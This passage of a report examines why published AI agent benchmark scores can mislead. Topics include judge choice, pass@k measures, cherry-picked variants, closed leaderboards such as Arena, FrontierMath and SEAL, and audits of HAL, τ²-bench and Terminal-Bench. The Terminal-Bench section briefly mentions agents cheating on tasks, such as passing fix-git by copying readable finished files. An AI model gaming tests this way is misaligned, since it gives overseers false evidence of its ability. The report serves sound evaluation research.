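| Sonnet 4.5 | Up to three | 7.17 | 3.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Final only | 9.50 | 7.50 |

Claude stayed ahead in every row, but the stricter question always reduced its lead. The reduction was small enough to be due to chance for Kimi K2.5 and for Sonnet 4.5 with one screenshot.

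The largest reduction probably occurs because the strict question groups unclear runs with clear failures, and Claude had more unclear runs than Qwen. When Wang and colleagues let Astra answer "unresolved", it did so for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. It found clear evidence of failure in 62.5% of Claude's runs and 74.3% of Qwen's.

In one task, the agent had to choose the product in the second row and second column of a page. Claude did so, but Qwen clicked the second item in the first row. The record given to the judge, Astra, didn't show where each product was on the page. Astra passed both agents when asked what had probably happened and neither when asked what the record supported, so the agents tied either way. Once the researchers added the positions to the record, Astra passed Claude and failed Qwen whichever question it was asked.

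Checking the judge against a better reference is of limited help, because the references disagree too. On the same runs, Claude led Qwen by 10.67 points when human experts assessed them, but by only 0.67 under the benchmarks' own automatic rewards. Correcting each agent's score can also make the measured lead less accurate. Compared with the automatic rewards, Astra's strict verdicts were 6.50 points too low for Qwen and 5.83 too low for Claude. These errors nearly cancelled, so the lead was only 0.67 points too large. A standard correction brought both scores closer to the automatic rewards, at 1.52 points too low for Qwen and 5.37 too high for Claude, but it left the lead 6.89 points too large.

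Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change the judge. For GPT-5's score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversation, OpenAI replaced the default judge, GPT-4o, with o3-mini because GPT-4o often scored replies wrongly. The new judge may well be better, but the resulting 69.6% isn't comparable with scores from the old one.

### Combining repeated attempts

The simplest way to combine several attempts at a task is to average their scores. This gives pass@1, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs.

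Two other measures answer different questions. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the standard estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the benchmark averages the results over its tasks.

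With six successes in ten attempts and k = 3, there are 120 possible groups of three attempts. Four groups contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 96.7%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 16.7%. The same ten attempts therefore score 17%, 60% (the plain success rate) or 97%, depending on the measure.

Teams can calculate the same measure in different ways. A team might cube the observed success rate of 60%, which gives 21.6% for pass^3. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average when there are few attempts, while the formula above is right on average. Two teams with identical records could therefore publish pass^3 scores 5 points apart.

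The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent C always solves the same 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent D has a 55% chance of solving each task.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Agent D | 55% | 91% | 17% |

D is better if the user can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running a proof checker, and can let the agent try three times. C is better for customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer and a wrong refund is costly. Some researchers also read a high pass@k as a sign that training could make the agent succeed more consistently. A high pass@k can be a reason to try such training, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that it neither predicts nor limits what the agent can do afterwards.

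A product can use best-of-n selection, in which the agent makes n attempts and a selector that can't see the hidden tests submits one of them. If D makes three attempts, a perfect selector would raise its score from 55% to 91%, the same as pass@3. A selector that picks a correct attempt 90% of the time when there is one would give D a score of 0.91 × 0.90, or about 82%, and one that chose at random would leave D at 55%.

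For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported a SWE-bench Verified score of 77.2%, averaged over ten trials, and a "high compute" best-of-n score of 82%. According to R&D World, Anthropic got the higher score by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke the visible tests, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Both scores are legitimate, but the higher one describes a system that uses more compute, so comparing it with a competitor's single-attempt score would be a mistake.

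Developers can also pick the best result across settings. In its Opus 4.1 announcement, Anthropic gave the higher of the scores with and without extended thinking, and stated which setting it had used for each benchmark. If two settings are equally good and each run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the higher of two single runs will average about 0.8 points above the true value.

### An audit of 50 repositories

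In April 2026, Masters and colleagues examined how software handles these choices by reading the code that deals with crashes, timeouts, unreadable judge replies and averaging in pinned versions of the 50 repositories mentioned in the first section. None of the repositories reported failed or skipped runs beside the headline score.

The repositories differed in how well they hid the failures. Nine entries in the audit logged them somewhere, though not beside the score. Another 31 dropped them with no visible count. The remaining 11 had the most serious faults, in which a failure could change the headline number without any sign. (These add up to 51 because one repository has two entries.)

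Two of the repositories handle an unreadable reply from a judge model differently. FastChat, the code behind a chatbot test called MT-Bench, rates the reply −1 and leaves it out of the average. OpenAI's Evals library can give it the lowest available score. This is the same choice as in the example of agents A and B, and a user who doesn't read the code won't know which rule applies.

Masters and colleagues also traced what four tools would do if a container timed out during the tests for a SWE-bench task. The official software would count the attempt as a failure. SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent would leave it out of the submission, which makes the denominator smaller. Verifiers, a training library, might recover it by retrying.

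The audit doesn't show how often any of this changes a published score. That depends on how often runs fail, and the researchers read code rather than counting failures. The sample also isn't random. They chose well-known repositories that calculate a score themselves, covering several categories, and they don't claim the result holds for all agent software. Fifteen of the 50 are mainly for training models, so some of the faults affect training metrics rather than leaderboards. Still, the sample includes SWE-bench, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, which are among the most widely used agent benchmarks.

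### The 37 discrepancies

Masters and colleagues also compiled 37 cases in which two conventions lead to different results or give the same name to different measurements. Of these, 22 concern task success, nine concern costs or token counts, and six concern timing. In one case, one tool counted 260,421 tokens for a request and another counted 130,213, because the first counted stored text twice.

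This list is weaker evidence about scoring rules than its length suggests. The researchers classify only five of the 37 cases as scoring the same output twice, and four of those concern costs or tokens. The fifth is a 15.6-point gap between two SWE-bench submissions that both used GPT-4o but ran on different harnesses, SWE-agent and Agentless, so most of the gap may have nothing to do with scoring. The largest gap in the list, up to 24.6 points, comes from changing the prompt on a multiple-choice test, which changes the model's output as well as how it is scored.

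### Re-grading the same outputs

A separate experiment by Masters and colleagues provides better evidence. They collected public archives of model outputs, converted each archive to a common format (the "rollout card", their proposed standard for publication), and re-graded the same outputs under different rules.

| Benchmark | Change in the rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Software that extracts and checks the answer | 0.6 points |
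| GPQA (science questions) | Software that extracts and checks the answer | 1.0 point |
| SWE-bench Verified | Count missing submissions as failures, or exclude them | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed matching rules or a language-model judge | 4.17 points |
| τ-bench | Check the final database, or compare the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Beat the median entrant, or win a gold medal | 20.9 points |

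Of the two GPT-4o entries on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. Excluding each agent's missing tasks raises SWE-agent's score by a ninth and Agentless's by less than a hundredth, so Agentless's lead shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points.

The researchers applied four graders to 5,064 saved BrowseComp answers. The graders disagreed about 274 of them (5.4%), and their total scores differed by up to 4.17 points, so some of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals.

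The τ-bench comparison used saved records of tool calls. One grader checks the final database and accepts any sequence of calls that produces the right result. The other graders compare the agent's calls with a reference list, either in order or as a set, and can fail an agent that reached the right result another way. Switching between these graders changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is the most worrying of the six results for leaderboard readers, because both kinds of grader are meant to measure whether the agent did the customer's task.

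MLE-Bench has agents enter past contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The same archived entries passed 34.2% of the time when success meant beating the median human entrant and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. This 20.9-point difference is the paper's headline figure but also its least surprising result, since winning gold is harder than beating the median. A pass rate can mislead readers if it is reported without defining success.

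These cases show that large effects are possible but don't establish that they are typical. The researchers could use only archives with enough detail to score in two ways, and they looked for benchmarks that already had at least two public rules. Benchmarks with one settled grader may be less sensitive. Masters and colleagues suggest that the effects grow with task complexity, which is plausible, but six benchmarks can't establish it when the rule change differed for almost every one. SWE-bench tasks are complex, and the effect there was only 2.3 points.

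### When a leaderboard doesn't publish its rule

Suppose a leaderboard excludes crashed runs without disclosing it, and its top system scores 75%. If 4% of that system's attempts crashed, counting them as failures would lower its score to 72%. A 3-point lead over a system that never crashed could come entirely from how crashes are scored. A 4% crash rate is realistic, given the 5.8% rate in Anthropic's memory experiment.

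Applying one rule to every entry is fairer than mixing rules, but a uniform rule can still favour one of two systems when they fail in different ways. Agents A and B changed places even though each rule applied equally to both. Wang and colleagues asked the judge the same question about both web agents, and the lead still fell from 8.33 to 1.33 points. If the rule is unpublished, the publisher can also try several and keep the one that gives the most attractive result.

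How large a lead must be for a reader to trust it depends on which scoring details the leaderboard omits. If the leaderboard defines success clearly but doesn't specify how it treats crashed runs, a 15-point lead will usually hold, as it did for Agentless. If it doesn't define success, even 15 points may not be enough, given the 16.9-point effect on τ-bench. For leads of 2 or 3 points, the order of the systems is unknown until the leaderboard publishes its definition of success and counts of each system's passes, failures and missing runs.

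## What can outsiders not check when a benchmark is closed?

An unpublished scoring rule is only one thing that can close a pipeline. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the benchmark, may also keep back the tasks, the harness, the time limits, or the number of versions a developer tried before choosing a score to publish. The argument against closed pipelines applies to all of these, and it has three steps:

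1. A gap between two scores is evidence that one system is better only if we can rule out other causes of the gap.
2. Outsiders can't rule out causes that lie in a hidden part of the pipeline.
3. Outsiders who accept the comparison anyway are therefore trusting the operator to have ruled those causes out.

Suppose system A scores 75% and system B scores 72% on a leaderboard that publishes only percentages. A may well be the better system, but the gap could also exist because A had more memory, B lost points to crashed containers, or A's developer practised on the tasks. An outsider could check each of these explanations with access to the whole pipeline, but not from the percentages alone.

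An outsider doesn't need to rule out other causes entirely, as long as they are known to be too small to explain the gap. The memory limits in Anthropic's experiment moved the score by 6 points, so similar limits could not plausibly explain a 40-point gap. Even a closed leaderboard can show that one system is far ahead of another, and a careful and honest operator can run a closed benchmark well. But when scores are close, an outsider can't be more confident in the comparison than in the people who ran it. Several disputes since 2024 provide some evidence of how much confidence those people deserve.

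### Publishing the best of ten

A developer can mislead readers without publishing a single false number. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 70%, and runs each one once. The random error of a run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten averages 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

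expected inflation = 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points

A developer who tests ten variants and publishes only the best result will report about 72.3% on average, while a competitor with an equally good model and only one run will average 70%. At least one of the ten variants will almost certainly beat its true score, with a probability of 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the best score |
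|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 27 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 3.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Outsiders who see only the published score can't correct for this gain because they don't know how many variants there were.

Testing several variants is a sensible way to find the best one, since they are rarely all equally good. Suppose the true scores of the ten variants also vary, again with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The winner's measured score will then average 3.3 points above that of a typical variant. Half of this lead is luck, so the published score is still about 1.6 points too high. The developer can remove the bias by running the winner again and publishing only the new result. But readers cannot tell from the score alone whether it came from a new run or from the run in which the variant won, so the developer needs to tell them.

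### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind is a chat benchmark, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. It shows a user two anonymous replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. A statistical model then estimates each system's strength from the votes. Arena involves no tools or containers, but picking the best of several noisy scores has the same effect on any benchmark, and an agent's developer has more settings to vary.

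Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers had been testing many unreleased models on Arena and publishing only the scores they liked. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They had noticed that one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in too few contests, and they learned about the private tests when they asked the organisers about it in November 2024. They then collected a sample of contests from January to March 2025 and found 10 private variants from Google, 27 from Meta just before it released Llama 4, and none from academic laboratories.

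*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much a developer could gain from multiple submissions to Chatbot Arena. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It pointed out that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It also noted, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer can exploit that noise by picking the higher score.

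The two sides also disagreed widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that such figures depend on a spread the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive.

The number of votes may explain some of this disagreement. The best of 50 equally good variants scores an average of 2.25 standard errors above its true score, so a gain of 11 points would fit a standard error of about 5. The margins Singh and colleagues report for the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11, and with that much noise the best of 27 variants would gain about 22 points. To tell which figure is closer for Meta, an outsider would need each variant's vote count and private score.

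Private tests also gave developers access to users' prompts, which they could train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but developers would still have a reason to want the data.

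Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, Arena labels a score preliminary if the votes predate the model's release, and the label stays until enough new votes arrive. If the old votes still count, an equal number of new votes would roughly halve the bias. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models retired without notice, compared with 47 on the official list.

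In April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place on Arena, and users wondered why it seemed worse than lower-ranked models. A news report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, suggests that Meta may have entered a version tuned for conversation that differed from the public one. When a developer gives Arena early access to a model, Arena now requires written confirmation that the public release will be identical, and it removes the model if the release differs.

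Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' first demand, which was to permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. Developers can still test several variants, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. Readers are better protected against lucky scores than they were in 2025, but they still can't tell how many variants a developer tested to get a winning one.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

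FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. Models may run Python code while they work, but the benchmark tests mathematics rather than the ability to act in an environment. It is relevant here because its funder was also a company whose models it tested, which could happen with any benchmark.

OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became public on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known OpenAI was involved. A month later, Fortune (2025) described the episode as "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

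Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

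The set of 50 problems was meant to allow an independent test. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained that one Epoch AI official had suggested this set already existed while another said the team was still working on it. He also complained that OpenAI would see the problem statements anyway. OpenAI had also promised Epoch AI not to train on the problems, but The Decoder reported that this agreement was only verbal.

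There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the promise. But a company that can run a test whenever it likes can benefit without training on it, by using the scores to choose between versions of a model. This brings back the problem of picking the best of ten.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%, 15 points below the score OpenAI had reported. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or a different selection of problems (one version of the benchmark had 180, another 290). OpenAI had not necessarily misled anyone, since in December it had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's result. But even though Epoch AI had built the benchmark, it could only guess at the cause of the gap because it had no access to OpenAI's own run.

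Since then Epoch AI has promised to disclose sponsors and their access from the start, and the benchmark's page carries a notice about OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that by June, 135 of the original 350 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, or 42% in total. Only 12 of the remaining 338 are public, so hardly anyone outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have found these errors.

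Epoch AI deserves credit for finding the errors and announcing them, as an honest operator of a closed benchmark should. The hidden errors had made the models look worse at mathematics than they were, but the damage to comparisons seems to have been limited. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the ranking stayed similar.

### A company that ranks its customers

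Scale AI sells training data to AI developers, and since 2024 it has also ranked their models on its SEAL leaderboards. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), the company promised private datasets that "can't be gamed". The first leaderboards covered chat skills, mathematics and coding. By the end of 2025, SEAL also covered agents, according to *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards* (2025) by Bing Liu, Scale AI's head of research.

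*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) describes two ways a ranking could be distorted when the company that runs it also sells training data to the developers being ranked. The company might deliberately choose test questions that suit its customers' models. It might also favor those models by accident, if the experts who write the training data also judge the answers and prefer the style they taught.

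To estimate the accidental effect, researchers used GPT-4o in place of the experts at one imaginary company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of those at another. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two trained models on 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on Claude's answers 49% of the time, while Claude preferred it 61% of the time. On a chess-style rating scale, that model was 7 points behind when GPT-4o judged and 81 points ahead when Claude did.

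The experiment shows that the bias can arise without bad intentions, but it gives little evidence of how large the bias would be at a real company. Language models stood in for human experts, and each trained model learned from only one of them, whereas a real developer buys data from many sources. Bansal and Maini also say they don't see the effect in SEAL's rankings. When a benchmark uses hidden tests to check whether code works, the judges' taste should matter less, although a customer could still benefit if its training tasks resembled the test tasks.

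Scale AI had some safeguards from the start. It normally ranks a model only if the developer has not encountered the test prompts before, and it marks any exceptions. It also planned to have outside organisations review its work. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues still list that review as planned. They note that outsiders can't verify SEAL's results, study the errors on particular tasks, or confirm that no model had seen the test data.

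The conflict of interest grew in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, according to Contrary Research. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has since taken first place on the public leaderboard of Scale AI's agent benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It scored 61.5% to GPT-5.4's 59.1%, a gap well within the margins of error. Muse Spark may simply be good at these tasks. Outsiders can re-run both models on the 731 tasks that Scale AI published, but not on the 276 private tasks, which come from 18 private codebases that startups supplied.

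The private tasks also show how hard it is to interpret a result without seeing the test. When Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* compared the two sets, both leading models did worse on the private one:

| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points |

Scale Labs takes this as a sign that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. That may be right, since the models can't have memorised code they never saw. But the private tasks may also be harder, or more of them may be broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports an OpenAI review that found flaws in roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. If the share of flawed tasks is higher in the private set, that could explain part of the drop, but only Scale AI and those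 it gives access to the set can check.

### Benchmarks that never leave the company

An agent company can also build a benchmark for its own use, perhaps from its customers' past requests, and then quote the results in its advertising. Everything about such a benchmark may be private, including the tasks and the number of earlier runs.

Suppose a company collects 200 support requests and compares its agent with a rival's. Its engineers have tried ten versions of their prompt on these requests and kept the one with the best score, while the rival's agent runs once with default settings. If the ten versions are equally good and the random error in each score is 1.5 points, the company's agent will score 2.3 points higher on average than an equally good rival. The engineers have probably also read the failed runs and fixed whatever went wrong, which can increase the advantage much more. They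 may not consider this cheating, because their job is to improve the agent on real requests.

A closed benchmark can be excellent for decisions inside the company that runs it, because the engineers can open every rollout, re-grade it and check whether a crash was the agent's fault. Outsiders who are shown the resulting percentage can do none of this. Private tasks limit what readers can check even when the tester has no product to sell. Arjmandi's comparison of harnesses used 80 private tasks, so readers can't tell whether those tasks suited one of the harnesses.

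### The coding scores of September 2026

The scores that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published in early September 2026 do concern agents, and the tests had public names. The hidden part was how each company had run them. On a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, the four companies' new models had these scores:

| Model | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% |
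| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% |

Marie compared the announcements line by line and found that each company had tested its own model and taken many of its competitors' scores from elsewhere. Google and Meta said so in their methodology notes. Marie inferred that OpenAI had done the same because a row of four Terminal-Bench scores in its table was identical to a row in Anthropic's.

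Copying a published score is fine if the conditions match. But a company can run its own new model with the newest harness and the highest reasoning setting, then list it beside an old score that a competitor got with less reasoning effort, as if the two had been tested head-to-head. Copying can also make a number look better supported than it is. Anthropic's and Google's tables both gave Opus 5 a score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but Google had copied Anthropic's figure, so there was only one measurement. Meta's table listed 68.3% for the same model.

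On AutomationBench, the disagreement was much larger:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |
| Opus 5's lead | 7.3 points | 3.6 points |

Meta and Anthropic both rank Opus 5 above GPT-5.6 Sol, so the order may be fairly reliable. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Meta's table is almost 20 points higher than Opus 5's score in Anthropic's, so a reader who mixed the two sources would get the order backwards. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, harness, tools, budgets or scoring. Nobody can narrow down the cause without both companies' settings and rollouts.

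### What can operators say in their defence?

Operators often have good reasons to keep parts of a benchmark private, besides keeping test answers out of training data. The startups behind SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks would probably not have shared their code if Scale AI had planned to publish it. Customer requests can contain names, passwords and business plans. Truong and colleagues mention that HELM, an unusually open benchmark from Stanford, withholds some of its medical questions to protect patients. A closed test on real company data may be more useful to a buyer than an open test on toy problems.

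These reasons justify hiding tasks and data, but operators have hidden much more. Arena could disclose how many variants a developer tested without exposing any user's prompts. Epoch AI could have named its funder without revealing any problems, if its contract had allowed it. Meta and Anthropic could publish the settings behind their AutomationBench scores without revealing any customer's data. Developers may prefer to keep failed variants quiet for commercial reasons, but that preference causes the bias, so it doesn't justify the secrecy.

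Operators can also point out that they have a reputation to lose. A leaderboard is of little use once people stop believing it, and an operator caught favouring one customer could lose the others. Closed tests can earn trust in this way, and Truong and colleagues cite the US standards institute NIST, which tests face-recognition software on secret images. Its results are widely trusted, partly because it has no commercial stake in them and publishes detailed reports on the errors.

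Reputation had some effect in the Arena and FrontierMath cases, since both operators changed their rules after public criticism. But an operator's reputation suffers only for problems that people discover. Arena's private tests came to wider attention because a competitor noticed something odd about its own model, and OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became public once OpenAI allowed it. An operator with a fully closed pipeline and no suspicious participants might never face such questions. A good reputation is therefore weak evidence for a lead of 2 or 3 points unless someone independent has been able to inspect the pipeline.

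## What have outsiders found in open benchmarks?

Outsiders have found large errors in some of the most carefully run open benchmarks. Liu, for example, spent a few days recomputing parts of two public leaderboards, HAL and τ²-bench, from their released files, without running agents or calling a model. Liu found errors in scores, costs and stored rollouts, even though HAL's team had built a shared evaluation framework partly to eliminate common bugs, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* explains.

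### A 13-point gap that came from the grader

HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both Tool-Calling, a harness specific to this benchmark, and the Generalist, HAL's general-purpose harness. In 41 of the 50 tasks, the reference solution reads or changes the airline's database. On those tasks, the Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower for eight of the nine models. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose harness is much worse at customer service.

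The real cause was how the Generalist closes conversations. It sends the customer one closing message and exits, but τ-bench only grades conversations that formally end. An earlier transfer to a human agent counted as an ending. Without one, the simulated customer usually didn't reply with the stop signal, and the attempt got a zero without being graded. The grader had run on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

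Liu then graded the missing attempts by replaying the agent's recorded actions on a fresh copy of the database and applying τ-bench's own rule. The Generalist's score over all its runs rose from 30% to 43%, and the two harnesses were now tied on the nine models they shared. With o4-mini, for example, the Generalist's score rose from 18% to 38%, compared with 41% for Tool-Calling.

Most of this gain comes from tasks that only require looking things up. τ-bench passes any attempt at these tasks that leaves the database unchanged, even if the agent achieved nothing, so this part of the gain is less impressive than it looks. Tasks that require a change to the database give better evidence. On those, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%, because the agent had made the required change in 23 ungraded attempts that HAL had recorded as failures.

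Liu's correction applies the same rule to both harnesses, but that rule has faults too. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems in their grading or wording, and it offers a cleaned set of 26. Each model's comparison also uses only 40 to 82 Generalist attempts, too few to tell whether a gap of a few points is real.

HAL's leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, marks every row as verified, meaning that HAL's team reproduced the result. That check could not reveal this error, because rerunning the same software leaves the same conversations ungraded.

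### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

HAL also reports what each run cost, and many of these figures are twice what they should be. When an agent calls a model, one layer of HAL's software logs the call and a layer beneath it can log the same call again. HAL added up both entries. Liu checked 134 runs and found that the reported usage was exactly double in 70 of them and correct in 46. One row lists $149.98 for a Claude Opus 4.1 run that cost $74.99. Whether a call is counted twice depends on the harness and the model's provider, so some agents look unfairly expensive next to others.

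Many of the stored rollouts also wrongly list the grader's actions as the agent's. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state of the database by carrying out the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. The environment records every action in one list, and HAL saved that list as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record contained the complete reference solution.

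This doesn't affect the published scores, but it would mislead anyone who studied the agents' behaviour or trained a model on the records. Deleting the last few actions doesn't reliably fix the records, because the grader's actions sometimes appear in the middle.

### Three ways to re-grade τ²-bench

τ²-bench provides a command for scoring old rollouts with new versions of its grader. Liu tried it on public rollouts from three of the benchmark's domains:

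| Domain | What was different | Effect of re-grading |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Corrected grading code, with a warning that scores were not comparable | One model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, with no such warning | Scores moved by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places |
| Telecom | The command misread how four files had been recorded | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

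The telecom files came from runs in "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and uses the customer's tools itself. The re-grading command detects this mode by checking for a specific agent name, but these files used a slightly different one, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. As a result, many of the agent's recorded actions failed. The command printed warnings about individual actions but still produced a score, and one result fell from 99% to 17%.

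The 82-point drop is the largest number in Liu's audit, but it matters less to leaderboard readers than the 13-point gap on HAL. The drop appears when someone re-grades those particular files, and Liu reports no leaderboard entry with such a score. The banking change reordered the official leaderboard, but it was a valid correction and the maintainers had announced it.

### What the maintainers fixed

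Liu reported the three HAL errors on 3 September 2026. On 7 October a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. By then the leaderboard carried warnings that some costs are too high, that the Generalist's airline scores are only a lower bound, and that users of the stored records should remove the grader's actions.

As of 3 November, HAL had not recalculated the costs or changed the stored records. Nobody from τ-bench or τ²-bench had replied to Liu's reports, and a volunteer's fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval.

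The first version of Liu's audit also contained a mistake, counting 73 of the Generalist's attempts as ungraded when the grader had run. Liu later corrected the figures publicly and released the scripts, so readers can check Liu's work as well as HAL's.

### Repairing a third of Terminal-Bench

Liu took the benchmarks' tasks and grading rules as given. Other audits have looked for faults in the tasks themselves. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a good test of how many faults remain when a benchmark is released carefully. According to the LessWrong post *Every benchmark is broken*, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, and the maintainers had an agent try to cheat on it.

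The post's writer gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for every task, and asked it to rate the tests from 1 to 5. It gave 15 of the 89 tasks a 3 or lower. The writer judged two of these to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to judge three more, which leaves ten apparent faults. In the fix-git task, the agent must recover lost changes to a website and merge them into the main version. The finished files were in a folder the agent could read, and the tests checked only the files' contents, so the agent could pass by copying them. In another task, regex-log, the reference solution broke the instructions.

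The writer asked for a "Terminal-Bench 2.1" that would simply fix such problems. The Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1 in May 2026, with changes to 28 tasks. Z.ai's earlier audit had flagged 11 of them, public bug reports covered five, and a new audit by Buchanan and colleagues added 14, with some overlap between the sources. Version 2.1 changed fix-git but not regex-log.

In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website (the maintainers had counted nine in their release note). Eight had problems with the environment, mostly too little memory or time. Some tasks had more than one fault.

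Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. The average pass rate on the repaired tasks rose from 35% to 48%, which raises the average score over all 89 tasks by about 4 points. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1 points, while the two weakest agents' scores fell slightly.

Five tasks accounted for most of the change. On one of them, polyglot-c-py, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% after a repair to the tests, which had been rejecting valid solutions. Some repairs made a task harder to pass. The pass rate on overfull-hbox fell from 53% to 37% after a repair to its environment, which had been allowing wrong answers to pass.

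The ranking changed much less than the scores. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each agent moved. The result was 0.958, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979, and no agent moved more than three places.

Many agents can change rank slightly even when the correlation is this high. With 19 agents and no ties, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to 48. No agent moved more than three places, so each adds at most 9 to that total, and at least six agents must have moved. Twelve agents moving two places each would give the same correlation. Some of the moves may be due to luck, since every agent had to attempt the tasks again.

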